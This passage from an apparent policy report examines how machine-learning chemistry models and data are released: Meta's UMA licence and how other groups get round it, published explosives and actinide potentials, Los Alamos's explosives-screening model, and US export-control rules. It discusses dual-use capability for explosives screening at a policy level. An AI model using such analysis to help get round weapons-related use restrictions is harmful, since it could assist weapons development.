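Refusals of applicants in China are easier to find for another of Meta's gated models, the image system SAM 3. In *Request to reset rejected SAM 3 access application*, Cymbidiumssp asked Meta to reconsider the application of an engineer at Wuhan University who wanted to map waste dumps. In *Request for reconsideration / reset of rejected SAM 3.1 access*, liangzi001, an independent developer in China, reported being refused without a stated reason. Both applicants had promised not to use the model for military purposes. Two complaints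 cannot establish a rule, but they are consistent with Meta screening applicants by country rather than by intended use.

After users download the models, Meta relies on other people to report violations and provides an email address for reports. The licence states that Meta "does not process any information" about how people use the models. There is no public sign that Meta has ever ended a chemistry licence or sued a user over one.

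This silence is common among AI developers. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reviewed ten leading companies as of 2023 and found that only three disclosed how they enforced their use policies. Meta may have acted privately, but outsiders cannot tell, including would-be violators weighing the chance of being caught.

### How other developers can avoid the restrictions

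The policy applies to Meta's weights and to models derived from them. It does not apply to a model that someone else trains from scratch on Meta's data, because CC BY 4.0 asks only for credit. Several groups have done this and chosen their own terms:

| Model trained on OMat24 | Developer | Terms for the weights | Ban on military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSEN-30M-OAM | Meta | OMat24 License | Yes |
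| UMA | Meta | FAIR Chemistry License | Yes |
| MACE-OMAT-0 | Cambridge-led group | Academic Software License | No |
| TACE-OAM-L | Zemin Xu and colleagues | CC BY 4.0 | No |

TACE-OAM-L is the clearest example of a potential trained on OMat24 but released without Meta's restrictions. Matbench Discovery's *tace oam l* lists the model's code under MIT and its weights under CC BY 4.0, with a combined score of 0.889, close to the leader's 0.913. An arms manufacturer that wants a strong potential for inorganic crystals can download it rather than break Meta's rules. Matbench Discovery's *nequip OAM L 0.1* describes another potential, which a Harvard-led team trained on OMat24, and classes it as open source with open data.

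The geographic exclusion has the same weakness. DeepModeling, whose DPA4 paper came from a mostly Beijing-based team, trained its own potentials on Meta's OMat24 data. Its model card, *DPA4 OMat24*, lists versions from August 2026 and compares their errors with those of Meta's EquiformerV2 models. Researchers in China who cannot get Meta's weights can therefore use DeepModeling's potentials instead.

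Code can be redistributed just as easily. OneScience's *UMA*, a version of the software from an account whose name suggests a link to the Chinese supercomputer maker Sugon, carries an MIT label. Its instructions direct users to Meta for the trained weights, which remain under Meta's terms. A user who reads only the label could easily assume that it covers the weights too.

Replacing UMA is harder than replacing a potential for crystals. Meta trained the small model for about ten days on 128 and then 256 Nvidia H200 chips, or roughly 1,900 chip-days. Most university groups could not afford that, but a large company or a government laboratory could. It is also far cheaper than repeating the 6 billion core hours used to produce OMol25. Most of the project's cost went into the data, which Meta released without the restrictions it placed on UMA.

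MACE-MH-1, the MACE model for materials, molecules and surfaces, is a ready-made alternative. It was first trained on 100 million OMat24 structures, according to ACEsuit's release notes, and MACE's documentation lists OMol25 and OC20 among its other training datasets. Its academic licence would let a university explosives group start using it immediately, but a company that wants a model as broad as UMA without Meta's policy would have to negotiate with the MACE developers or train its own.

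### What the terms still achieve

The restrictions are more useful against organisations than against individuals. A defence contractor that downloads UMA has given Meta its corporate name and accepted a contract under California law. If the contractor breaches the policy, Meta can end the licence, which requires the contractor to delete the weights, and could also sue for breach of contract. Large companies generally review licences before their engineers build on a model, so many would drop UMA without any action from Meta.

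The licence also requires anyone who redistributes UMA to keep the same terms, so no one can lawfully fine-tune it on explosives and publish the resulting model without the policy. Users must acknowledge the model, which makes improper use visible in published research, though not in classified or commercial work.

Like any use policy, the terms affect only people who care about the contract. They can also deter people they were not meant to stop. ScanCode LicenseDB's *FAIR Chemistry License v1* (2025) lists the licence as "Permissive", and a company that trusted this label could build UMA into software for the nuclear power industry before anyone read the policy. White and colleagues would call the model source-available because of its use restrictions.

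Meta has shown no sign of changing its release policy. The May 2026 revision of the OMat24 paper still lists open data and a custom licence for the weights, and Meta's *FAIR Chemistry* collection shows updates to the OMol25 repository in mid-2026. Meta also continues to publish weights in other fields. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a large language model in October. If Meta withdrew UMA, other groups could still train models on OMat24 and OMol25 and release them under their own terms.

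## Potentials built for explosives and nuclear materials

Meta's licence prohibits using UMA for weapon development or nuclear work. Researchers in both fields have built and published their own potentials. An explosives laboratory in Beijing has released two, EMFF-2025 and EMFF-MACE. A group at the University of Osaka has released MACE-Osaka26, which covers 97 elements and is meant for work such as designing reactor fuel. The three papers name no restrictions comparable to Meta's, and none discusses misuse in its main text.

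### One potential for 20 explosives

Experiments on explosives are hazardous, and the molecules break apart too quickly for most instruments to follow, so researchers rely heavily on simulation. DFT is too slow for most of these simulations, so researchers usually use ReaxFF, a traditional hand-tuned potential that can describe reactions. ReaxFF is much faster, but its results can differ greatly from DFT's, especially for molecules it was not tuned for.

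Much of this work has a safety purpose. Knowing how an explosive decomposes in heat helps people decide how to store and transport it, and judge which compounds are least likely to go off in an accident. A paper on decomposition is usually useful to weapon designers as well.

In *A General Neural Network Potential for Energetic Materials*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2025) asked whether a single potential could describe many explosives. They work at the State Key Laboratory of Explosion Science and Safety Protection at the Beijing Institute of Technology. Their model, EMFF-2025, covers 20 known compounds, including TNT, that contain only carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen. The paper proposes no new compounds.

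The team started from its own earlier model of three explosives. On TNT, which was not in that model's training data, the average energy error was 1.08 eV/atom, about twenty times the margin that decided stability in the example of elements A and B. The team then added compounds one after another. It trained four copies of the network from different random starts and used the differences between their predictions to choose which structures to calculate with DFT, a form of the active learning that GNoME also used. This added 6,900 structures, about a fifth of the final 33,900. The finished model's average energy error was at most 0.065 eV/atom for each compound. Its predicted crystal dimensions were off by 1% to 5% on average, compared with 3% to 9% for ReaxFF.

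The early failure on TNT helps show what the released model can do. Errors on the next two unseen compounds were smaller, at 0.63 and 0.33 eV/atom, but still too large to rely on. Someone studying a new explosive would probably need to run new DFT calculations before trusting EMFF-2025.

### EMFF-MACE and the limits of its predictions

The same laboratory published EMFF-MACE in October 2026. In *Shock Loading Accesses Reaction Pathways beyond Accelerated Thermolysis*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether a shock wave simply makes an explosive decompose faster than heat does, or makes it decompose by a different chemical route. They simulated both and compared the mixtures of molecules at matching stages of the reaction. The mixtures overlapped by an average of 94% a fifth of the way through but only 26% at the end, even though the main stable products were similar. The routes seem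 to differ, but the two simulations also differed in temperature and pressure, so the team could not separate the effects of compression and heating.

For this work the team expanded its dataset to 60,900 structures, adding strongly deformed crystals of three compounds. The average energy error was 0.019 eV/atom. The team also predicted detonation properties for ten of the 20 compounds. The predicted velocities differed from reference values, taken from experiments, other simulations and established codes, by 6.1% on average, and the pressures by 26.9%.

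EXPLO5, one of those established codes, calculates detonation properties by assuming that the reaction products reach chemical equilibrium. Wen and colleagues ran it on the same ten compounds and identified experimental measurements for five of them. The last two rows below are averages calculated from their published values.

| Prediction and reference | Velocity deviation | Pressure deviation |
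|---|---|---|
| EMFF-MACE against mixed reference values | 6.1% | 26.9% |
| EMFF-MACE against experiments, five compounds | about 7% | about 20% |
| EXPLO5 against experiments, same five compounds | about 2% | about 5% |

The experimental samples had slightly different densities from the simulated ones, so the last two rows are approximate. Even so, the older code is clearly better at predicting performance. An average velocity error of 6% may be enough to tell a weak explosive from a powerful one, but not to choose between similar compounds. A pressure error of 27% is too large for most engineering decisions.

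EMFF-MACE also cannot replace field tests. It simulates a small, regular piece of crystal, while a real charge contains grains, pores and often a binder, all of which affect how it behaves. The potential is useful for studying the reactions that lead to the end state, which was Wen and colleagues' aim. An equilibrium code gives only the end state.

Both models are public. The EMFF-2025 preprint announced an open-source model on GitHub, and the journal version, *EMFF-2025*, followed in December 2025. For EMFF-MACE, Wen and colleagues list the trained potential, simulation inputs, analysis scripts and supporting data in the same repository. Neither paper names a licence. Judging by the papers' descriptions, a state explosives laboratory has released more of its model than DeepMind released of GNoME, which DeepMind promoted for batteries and superconductors.

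### Did open models save explosives researchers any work?

EMFF-MACE has the same network design as MACE-MP-0, but the team trained it on its own explosives data and did not start from the Cambridge group's weights. The team used DeePMD-kit, an open package that includes a plug-in for MACE networks. Because the design was open, the laboratory did not have to invent one, but it still had to produce the DFT data.

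It is unclear how much the design improved accuracy. EMFF-MACE reproduces crystal dimensions to within 1.2% on average, better than most of EMFF-2025's results, but it also had almost twice as much data. EMFF-2025 gives better evidence that fine-tuning saves work, since four fifths of its data came from the earlier project. However, those savings came from the laboratory's own model and data, not a universal potential.

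At least one group has fine-tuned released universal weights on an explosive. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Construction of Machine Learning Potentials for Reactive Behavior in Energetic Materials*, studied a known explosive that resists impact but is sensitive to shock. Some of the team work at an institute of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. They fine-tuned NEP89, a universal potential for 89 elements, on about 5,000 structures, but only to compare it with their own potential, which they trained from scratch on 13,680 configurations. Their own potential was more accurate and faster.

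The comparison put NEP89 at a disadvantage. Its fine-tuning data came from sampling the crystal under pressure, to improve its description of compression, while the team's own model also learned from structures sampled for heat and shock reactions. Dong and colleagues did not report how many DFT calculations fine-tuning had saved, or test how well NEP89 would have done with the full dataset. They also tested EMFF-2025, which had not been trained on this explosive, and again preferred their own model. Another universal potential, CHGNet, had a minor role in supplying starting values for the DFT calculations.

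In the same study, a comparison model trained on structures from conventional DFT simulations had very low force errors on its test set but still did not reliably describe how the crystal behaves. The structures were mostly low-energy arrangements, so the test did not cover the rare events that matter in an explosion. Any released potential with low average errors may therefore still be unsuitable for simulating explosives.

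Studies of other materials differ on how much released weights help. The tutorial *Fine-Tuning Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* finds that fine-tuning MACE-MP-0 needs less data than training from scratch. In *Data-Efficient Construction of Material-Specific Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials from Ab Initio Molecular Dynamics* (2026), MACE models trained from scratch did at least as well as fine-tuned ones. In one comparison, the average force error was 0.013 eV/Å with training from scratch and 0.030 eV/Å with fine-tuning. But with only 200 or 2,000 training structures, the models trained from scratch gave less smooth energy curves.

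The amount of data may explain much of the disagreement. Batatia and colleagues typically used about 100 snapshots, and with so few, starting from a pretrained model helps a lot. The explosives projects used between 13,680 and 60,900 structures, and with that much data the starting weights probably matter much less.

Released weights could also reduce the work of collecting data for fine-tuning, because a universal potential can generate the structures, as it did for Batatia and colleagues. *Universal Interatomic Potentials as Configuration-Space Generators for One-Shot and Iterative Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests this on materials that include a lithium-silicon compound and a potassium hydroxide solution, but no explosives, so how much work it would save for explosive chemistry remains unknown.

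### Running released weights without retraining

The savings are clearer when researchers only need to know how molecules pack into a crystal. In *Benchmarking Universal Machine Learning Force Fields for Crystal Structure Prediction*, Mukta, Ridwan and colleagues (2026) at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte and Los Alamos National Laboratory relaxed 14,085 known crystals whose molecules contain chemical groups typical of explosives. They used released weights for MACE-MP-0, MACE-OFF and UMA without fine-tuning. A typical relaxation took less than an hour on one processor thread.

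A run counted as a success if the forces became small enough and the molecule stayed intact. MACE-MP-0 succeeded on 97.6% of the crystals, and MACE-OFF and UMA each on 99.9%. About a third of MACE-MP-0's failures came from one chemical family that its training data probably lacked. Relaxing the molecules first with an older, conventional force field reduced failures and cut total computing time by 15% to 30%.

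These rates are less impressive than they look because the runs started from experimentally measured structures, whereas a search for an unknown crystal structure starts from much rougher guesses. When the team slightly changed the starting structures, MACE-OFF nearly always reached the same final energy, while UMA sometimes reached a quite different one. Mukta and colleagues therefore recommend MACE-OFF and warn that UMA may be risky for screening energetic crystals.

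A simulation in which a molecule stays intact also doesn't show whether the model correctly describes how it breaks apart. *Train for Accuracy, Execute at Scale* (2026) does run released MACE-OFF23 weights on a shocked explosive crystal of about 200,000 atoms, but mainly to demonstrate scale, and it cautions that the result does not validate the model quantitatively.

UMA's results are notable because Meta had removed explosive-like molecules from part of its training data. *Open Molecular Crystals 2025 (OMC25) Dataset and Models* (Gharakhanyan, Barroso-Luque and colleagues, 2025) describes that part, which contains 27 million molecular crystal structures. The researchers began with 61,489 molecules and excluded "potentially energetic" ones, which left about 50,000. They also discarded frames in which molecules broke apart or merged. These exclusions make UMA a less natural starting point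 for explosives than its broad coverage suggests.

Gharakhanyan and colleagues explain that they removed the broken molecules to avoid unrealistic crystals and chemical reactions, but give no reason for excluding the energetic ones. The motive may have been safety, data quality or both, since unstable molecules are awkward to include in a dataset meant for drugs and organic electronics. UMA still relaxed nearly all the crystals in the benchmark by Mukta and colleagues, who suggest that the exclusion may have contributed to the few failures. Filtering training data seems to have been a weak barrier for this task, though it may matter more for reactions.

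The benchmark also shows how unclear Meta's use policy can be. Los Alamos is a nuclear weapons laboratory, and its internal research programme was the study's main funder. Relaxing published crystals is very different from developing a weapon, so the study may well comply with Meta's ban on military uses. The paper does not mention Meta's terms. Its data and scripts are public.

### A 97-element potential for nuclear materials

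Spent reactor fuel contains americium, curium and other heavy elements called minor actinides. They are so radioactive and toxic that experiments on them are difficult and expensive, and many properties of their compounds have not been measured. In *Expanding Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials to 97 Elements Towards Nuclear Applications*, Kuroda, Ishihara and colleagues (2026) present MACE-Osaka26 as a way to estimate those properties by computer. They name only civil uses: reactor fuels that recycle minor actinides, solid materials for holding nuclear waste, americium power sources for spacecraft, and ceramics for extreme environments.

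The Osaka team added americium, curium, californium, francium, astatine, radium, polonium and radon to the 89 elements in MPtrj. MPtrj already included uranium and plutonium, the two metals most closely associated with nuclear weapons, so MACE-MP-0 had covered both more than two years earlier. Interatomic potentials contain no nuclear physics, so they cannot predict fission or a chain reaction. The added risk for weapons work therefore looks small, although a potential could help someone study the metallurgy of nuclear materials.

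The Osaka team's new dataset, HE26, has 59,438 structures. Some came from a public crystal database and the literature, but the largest group consists of computer-generated mixed oxides with the same crystal structure as common reactor fuels. The team combined HE26 with MPtrj and OFF23, an open set of organic molecules. HE26 makes up only about 2% of the combined training data, so the project relied far more on open resources than EMFF-MACE did. The team trained a new model with the public MACE code, largely following MACE-MP-0's settings, and did not need MACE-MP-0's weights.

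Accuracy on the new elements is harder to judge because Kuroda and colleagues considered the HE26 dataset too small to set some structures aside for testing. They measured the average energy error, 0.045 eV/atom, on the same structures they had used for training and validation, so it shows how well the model fits those structures but not how well it would work on an unfamiliar americium compound. For mixed oxides, the predicted crystal dimensions were within about 0.005 Å of DFT on average. The predictions were much less accurate for pure heavy elements and their simple oxides, for which the dataset has only 42 distinct structures.

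The comparison with experiments is more informative. Kuroda and colleagues predicted how well eight actinide oxides conduct heat, which matters because fuel that conducts heat poorly runs hotter. The predictions were consistent with the available measurements over a wide temperature range. The model also reproduced the sharp drop in conductivity when americium is added to uranium oxide, although the simulated material contained 25% americium and the measured one 20%.

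The underlying DFT is also flawed. In experiments, actinide oxide crystals shrink steadily from one element to the next, but DFT predicts a slight expansion at curium, and MACE-Osaka26 reproduces the error. Kuroda and colleagues suspect the PBE functional, which is also inaccurate for plutonium, and call for better electronic calculations and more comparison with experiments. More data of the same kind would not fix the problem. An engineer designing fuel or a waste store would still need measurements before relying on the predictions.

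The MACE-Osaka26 team published the model and its final training data on GitHub. In the paper, they call the model open-source but name no licence, and their discussion of limitations covers missing physics and sparse data. Reactor engineers and weapons laboratories alike can use the model without running into MatterGen's missing elements or Meta's nuclear ban.

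## Los Alamos: screening molecules for new explosives

EMFF-MACE simulates known explosives, while researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, have used machine learning to search for new ones. In April 2026 they posted a paper on a model that predicts how well a molecule would perform as an explosive. The laboratory cleared the paper for public release, but the researchers offer only part of their data, on request, and say nothing about releasing the code or the trained model.

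### A filter for explosives

Established methods can calculate how an explosive would perform, but they need accurate material properties that take a lot of time and resources to obtain. In *Active Learning for Generalizable Detonation Performance Prediction of Energetic Materials*, Ullberg, Davis and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict performance from molecular structure alone, which is orders of magnitude faster. The network screens molecules much as a stability predictor screens crystals.

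The team used active learning, as DeepMind did for GNoME, adding molecules in batches that expanded the training set from about 17,000 to more than 38,000. The network's accuracy depended heavily on the variety of its training data. The first version's average error in detonation velocity was 173 metres per second on molecules like those it had trained on, but 683 on the first batch of new ones. The error fell to 206 by the third batch, then jumped to 2,105 on the fourth, whose chemistry was largely missing from the training data. After the team added that batch to the training data, the error on the fifth was 275.

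Ullberg and colleagues then ran the trained network on more than 1.5 billion molecules. It predicted high scores for about 10,000 of them under both calculation methods it was trained to imitate.

The network learned from computed values, so its reported accuracy measures how closely it reproduces the results of older methods, not how closely it matches field tests. A high score also doesn't show whether a chemist could make the compound, or whether anyone could store or handle it safely. According to *Validating chemistry-based models for the sub-shock sensitivity of energetic materials*, a 2025 conference abstract, making new energetic materials is typically slow, and chemists abandon most new explosive molecules early because of poor handling safety, performance or density. A faster filter helps more with performance and density than with handling safety.

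### What the authors offer

The paper's abstract and its availability statement don't match. In the abstract, Ullberg and colleagues describe "the largest publicly available database" of potential explosives of the common type made from carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen. At the end of the paper, they write that "a subset" of the 38,000-molecule dataset can be made available "upon reasonable request". A database that people must ask for, and may receive only in part, is not publicly available in the usual sense. As of early December 2026, there was no sign of a later version, public repository or journal article that would settle the question, or of public weights.

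The authors don't explain which part of the data they would share or why they are withholding the rest. Hazard is the obvious guess, but licensing could also be the reason. The starting molecules appear to come from a subscription database of crystal structures, whose licence may not let the team share them. MatterGen's developers withheld some reference structures for a similar reason. "Available on request" is also a stock phrase in scientific papers. The statement is therefore weak evidence that anyone made a safety decision about the dataset.

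This is one of the most closed releases covered so far. Outsiders get only a paper and perhaps some training data, whereas even DeepMind published GNoME's predictions.

Besides describing their method, Ullberg and colleagues analyse what separates strong explosives from weak ones, and anyone can read that analysis without requesting the data. They conclude that their findings reinforce established chemical intuition and add some subtler signals, so a specialist probably already knows most of what the analysis shows.

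### The companion models

A second Los Alamos paper from the same internal research project, *Generative Chemical Language Models for Energetic Materials Discovery* (Salij et al., 2026), adapts the methods behind text generators to write out molecules instead of sentences. The team trained general models on molecules from drug research, then fine-tuned them on energetic materials to propose new candidates in a field where good data are scarce.

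Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) released the weights of its general series of models under the MIT licence, which is much freer than the terms for the screening data. The laboratory does not mention the explosives-tuned versions in its release note, so the note is not evidence that they are public.

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Screening paper | Public, "authorized for unlimited release" |
| Screening dataset, about 38,000 molecules | A subset on reasonable request |
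| Screening code and weights | No terms stated |
| General-purpose language models | Weights released under MIT |
| Explosives-tuned language models | Not named in the release note |

Los Alamos National Laboratory's model card for *Xhem GPT 2* (2026), an improved general model, describes a small network of about 40 million parameters, trained on general molecules and meant to be adapted to particular areas of chemistry. Its risk section is one sentence: "This model may be used to create molecules that carry potential risks." That is vague, but it is more than Microsoft wrote about misuse in MatterGen's card. The laboratory adds that it may provide full evaluation data "after reasonable request and according to the proper channels". The screening paper has similar wording, and finding it here too, in the card for a general model, is another reason not to read too much into the phrase.

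Los Alamos National Laboratory has also supported far larger open releases. It took part in OMol25, the molecular dataset used to train Meta's UMA, and one of its researchers praised the release for giving everyone more than 100 million DFT calculations to train on. The laboratory seems to help publish general chemistry data in bulk, but mostly not to release datasets and models specific to explosives. This pattern is consistent with concern about hazard, but the laboratory has not described it as a policy.

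### How Los Alamos clears work for release

The screening paper is numbered LA-UR-26-22356. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *What are LA-URs?* explained in 2004 that the letters stand for "Los Alamos Unlimited Release" and that the laboratory's Classification Group assigned the numbers. The label is routine and covers anything from a one-paragraph abstract to a 1,000-page report. Another archived version of the page adds that staff also review these documents for potentially sensitive information before making them public. Authors apparently apply through an internal system called RASSTI, judging by the title of a 2017 staff presentation, *How to Get an LA-UR*.

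*Public Releasability of Technical Information* (Collins, 1996), written from the laboratory's library, is the fullest public account of what the label "publicly releasable" means. It applies to information that reviewers have found would pose no danger, and break no other information controls, if any person or organisation at home or abroad received it. The controls come from federal and state law, Energy Department orders and local practice. Some unclassified subject areas were exempt from formal classification review. The laboratory also printed a notice on the paper stating that it does not endorse a publication's viewpoint or guarantee that it is technically correct.

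The Department of Energy oversees the laboratory and sets the wider rules for releasing results. An order from the Department of Energy (2010) required laboratories to review results for public release as appropriate and to check anything potentially classified. The 2024 version of the department's *Scientific and Technical Information Management*, in force when both Los Alamos papers appeared, added requirements for protecting certain unclassified information. In August 2026 the department replaced it with a new order, *Scientific and Technical Information Management* (2026), which lists the protected categories, which include classified, export-controlled and nonproliferation information. It requires laboratories to make everything else public as soon as practicable. Los Alamos National Laboratory also has an export control team, and slides from the laboratory cover the legal exemptions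 for published research.

A newer set of rules covers AI models directly but largely omits explosives. The Department of Energy's *The Science & Technology (S&T) Risk Matrix* (2026) limits what laboratories may share with China, Russia, Iran, Belarus and North Korea in six areas, including AI and batteries. The department wrote it to protect economically valuable research that classification and export rules do not already cover. A model built for a particular field is rated based on that field's own rating, so a battery model can fall under the matrix. Explosives are not one of the six areas, which leaves explosives models mainly to the older controls.

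Software is reviewed separately from papers. According to *Software Disclosure/Distribution*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory page archived in 2009, the Classification Office had to review code before anyone distributed it, and the technology transfer office then assessed its intellectual property. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the sister weapons laboratory, lists four reviewers for open-source code, including the funding directorate and an office for classification and export control. The general language models at Los Alamos have their own release number. The release number on the screening paper therefore shows that reviewers cleared the paper, but not whether they cleared, refused or never considered the dataset or the weights.

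The label also doesn't show how the reviewers reasoned. They may have asked whether a reader could rebuild the dataset from the text, or only checked the text against lists of protected information. Los Alamos has not published an assessment, so outsiders cannot compare the decision with the marginal-risk method that Kapoor and colleagues proposed.

Reviews can also go wrong. Collins describes a large declassification programme of 1971 to 1975 that had so many problems that Los Alamos stopped accepting its decisions without a second review. The library could hold back a paper report during that review, but a laboratory cannot hold back a preprint that people have already downloaded.

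### Does holding back the data help?

On a favourable reading, Los Alamos found a workable compromise. Other scientists can study and criticise the method, but anyone who wants the data has to request it from the authors, who can then ask who the person is and what the data are for. If the authors take that conversation seriously, it could be a better check than a gated download like Meta's.

The errors on unfamiliar molecules also suggest that the withheld data are valuable. Someone who knew the method but trained on a narrower set would probably get a model that does well in its own tests but fails on new chemistry. The released language models capture a lot about general molecules, but they would also need explosives data to be much use for screening explosives. If the laboratory wanted to control only one thing, the explosives data would be a sensible choice.

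The unfavourable reading is that the paper gives other groups most of what they need to produce similar data, so a state laboratory with its own explosives programme would hardly need to request the data from Los Alamos. The dataset is small by the standards of the field. OMat24 has about 3,000 times as many entries, though the two kinds of calculation are not directly comparable. Ullberg and colleagues took the molecules they screened from existing collections, and they cite earlier explosives models and an open dataset of energetic materials from 2022.

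Withholding the data probably does little to slow a government programme, which has the chemists, the computing time and very likely its own records. It is a bigger obstacle for a small group or an individual, but after the screening they would still face the much harder problems of making a new compound and handling it safely. The restriction may affect ordinary researchers most, including some who work on explosives safety. Without the data or the model, they cannot check the reported accuracy, much as they cannot check GNoME's hit rate.

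How well the arrangement works also depends on what counts as a "reasonable request". The paper gives no criteria and does not specify who decides, whether a foreign university would qualify, or whether a recipient could pass the data on. Users of UMA can at least read Meta's list of forbidden uses.

If the screening study is published in a journal under the Department of Energy's data rules, its authors will have to release the data behind it or give the department a reason for withholding them. According to *DOE Data Management*, the University of Oregon's summary of the rules, which took effect in October 2025, researchers with department funding should make the data behind a peer-reviewed paper freely available when the paper appears. The department allows exceptions, including for security, but expects researchers to set out the limits in a data plan and describe how others could validate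 the results without the data.

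## What export-control law says about publishing these models

Los Alamos checks research against export-control law before releasing it, and US companies and universities must follow the same law. The two main sets of rules are the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) and the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR). ITAR covers weapons and other military items. EAR covers dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses, and many ordinary products. Both apply to information as well as objects but exempt most information that is already public, so an open model for batteries or alloys rarely causes difficulty. Models and data made for explosives are harder cases, as are weights that a developer gives only to approved users.

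### Explosives on the munitions list

ITAR applies to items on the US Munitions List, and Category V of that list covers explosives, propellants and related chemicals. It names dozens of explosives. An explosive that is neither named there nor covered by the corresponding entry on the Commerce Department's control list is also covered if its detonation velocity exceeds 8,700 metres per second or its detonation pressure exceeds 34 gigapascals. A new compound that exceeds either threshold can therefore be controlled as soon as a chemist makes it. Category V also covers classified explosives and, with some exceptions, experimental ones that the Defense Department has funded under contracts since January 2015.

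The controls also cover "technical data", which eCFR's *Technical data* defines to include information required to design, develop, produce or test a military item, and software directly related to one. The definition excludes general scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities. According to eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*, anyone in the US normally needs a licence to disclose technical data to a foreign person, even in conversation.

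The definition does not mention model weights. MACE-MP-0 has no closer connection to explosives than to salt or steel, so it is hard to see how it could be "directly related" to a military item. It is less clear whether a model trained only on explosives would qualify. One could argue that software for predicting how explosives behave helps people develop them, or that such a model mostly captures general chemistry and nobody needs it to make any particular explosive. A developer who is unsure can ask the State Department for a formal determination.

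### Commerce's wider but lighter controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rules cover almost everything in the United States and everything of US origin elsewhere, but an item can be "subject to the EAR" without needing a licence. Items that are not on Commerce's control list are classified as EAR99, and exporters can send them to most countries without a licence, as long as the recipient and intended use are not prohibited.

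Other agencies control some exports of nuclear technology. The Department of Energy, for example, controls exports of technology for producing special nuclear material, which is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. An American counterpart to MACE-Osaka26 might need a check against those rules, although a potential that predicts how well reactor fuel conducts heat is very different from a method for producing plutonium.

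Helping someone use a published model can still be unlawful. The EAR separately restrict what US persons may do to support nuclear explosives, missiles, and chemical or biological weapons. ITAR also controls "defense services", so an American who helped a foreign group apply a public model to a listed explosive could need approval, even though the group needed none to download the model.

### What counts as public

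Both regimes exclude published information and fundamental research, but they define these differently:

| | ITAR | EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Posting on a public website | Not a listed route by itself | Counts as publication |
| Fundamental research | At accredited US universities and colleges | At any organisation, if the researchers are free to publish and intend to |
| Government review | Data approved for unlimited release are exempt, even if unpublished | Research at federal laboratories can stay exempt while it goes through review |

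The Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain* lists the ways information can enter the public domain under ITAR, including through bookshops, libraries, patents and open conferences in the United States. A general public release counts only "after approval by the cognizant U.S. Government department or agency". An author therefore can't safely assume that uploading technical data about a listed explosive puts it in the public domain.

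According to Export Law Blog, the State Department once held that pictures on the internet were not in the public domain. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015) proposed a new definition of public domain, but the version in force in February 2026 still did not mention websites, so universities have had to interpret it themselves. The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* includes websites "with no access controls", a reasonable but unofficial reading.

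The EAR are much clearer. Unclassified technology or software is "published" once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on an open website meets this definition. Authors may also send manuscripts, datasets and algorithms to journals or to researchers doing fundamental research, provided they intend to make the work public if it is accepted.

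Zeitouni (2022) argues that regulators have in effect used this exemption to label public software harmless, regardless of what a particular piece of code can do. One exception is files that a machine can use directly to make a firearm or its frame, which remain subject to the EAR even after someone posts them online. Commerce can therefore exclude a type of file from the general exemption because it is too hazardous, but it has not done so for explosives models.

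Under the exemption, restrictions that a company adds partly for safety can increase its legal obligations. Weights released under an MIT licence are clearly published, because anyone may pass them on. Meta's terms for UMA, however, require users to identify themselves and exclude some countries, so the weights may not count as published in the legal sense and may remain subject to the EAR.

### Where lawyers disagree about weights

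It is unclear whether weights are "software" or "technology" under the EAR. The distinction hardly matters for published weights, because the exemption covers both. It could matter more under ITAR, which controls information if it is *required* for a military item, but software if it is *directly related* to one.

Constitutional protection for publishing model weights is also unsettled. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections even so. If a court treated weights as speech, it would probably examine a ban on publishing them much more strictly than a ban on shipping chips.

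Hosted models raise a different problem because users never receive the weights. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its Claude models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality and disabled both models worldwide. Lawfare described the licence requirement as the first US export control on an AI model rather than on chips. The government later lifted the control on one of the models, Fable 5, according to Feedbagel's *Trump Administration Uses Export Controls to Shut Down Anthropic's AI Research Tool*.

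The order raised the question of whether access to a hosted model counts as an export. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has great power over such models but no coherent framework for using it. The episode shows that Commerce can act against a named model without writing a general rule. Such an order would do little to restrict MatterGen or MACE-MP-0, whose weights are already public.

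A model's outputs could also be controlled information, a question Just Security calls largely unaddressed. For materials models, it would arise if someone used an openly published potential to calculate unpublished data about a listed explosive. Those results could be subject to export controls even if the model itself was exempt.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule (BIS, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). It mainly concerned exports of advanced chips, but it also created a control-list entry, 4E091, for the weights of some AI models. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* notes that this would have been the first export control on model weights.

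The entry covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. *The Open Weight Paradox* explains that the entry excluded all open weights by applying the EAR's existing test of what counts as published. A developer could therefore have avoided the control by posting the weights for everyone, including the foreign governments the control was meant to exclude. The article argues that the exemptions made the rule largely symbolic. That is a little harsh, since the rule would still have applied to closed models that a company wanted to move abroad.

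None of the materials models would have come near the threshold. Each estimate below is the model's training time multiplied by the top 16-bit speed of the chips used to train it. No training run sustains that speed, so the true figures are lower.

| Model | Training time | Operations, at most | Threshold divided by this |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatterGen base model | About 6 days on 8 A100 chips | 1.3 × 10²¹ | About 77,000 |
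| MACE-MP-0, medium | About 2,600 hours on one A100 | 2.9 × 10²¹ | About 34,000 |
| UMA, small | About 1,900 chip-days on H200s | 1.6 × 10²³ | About 600 |

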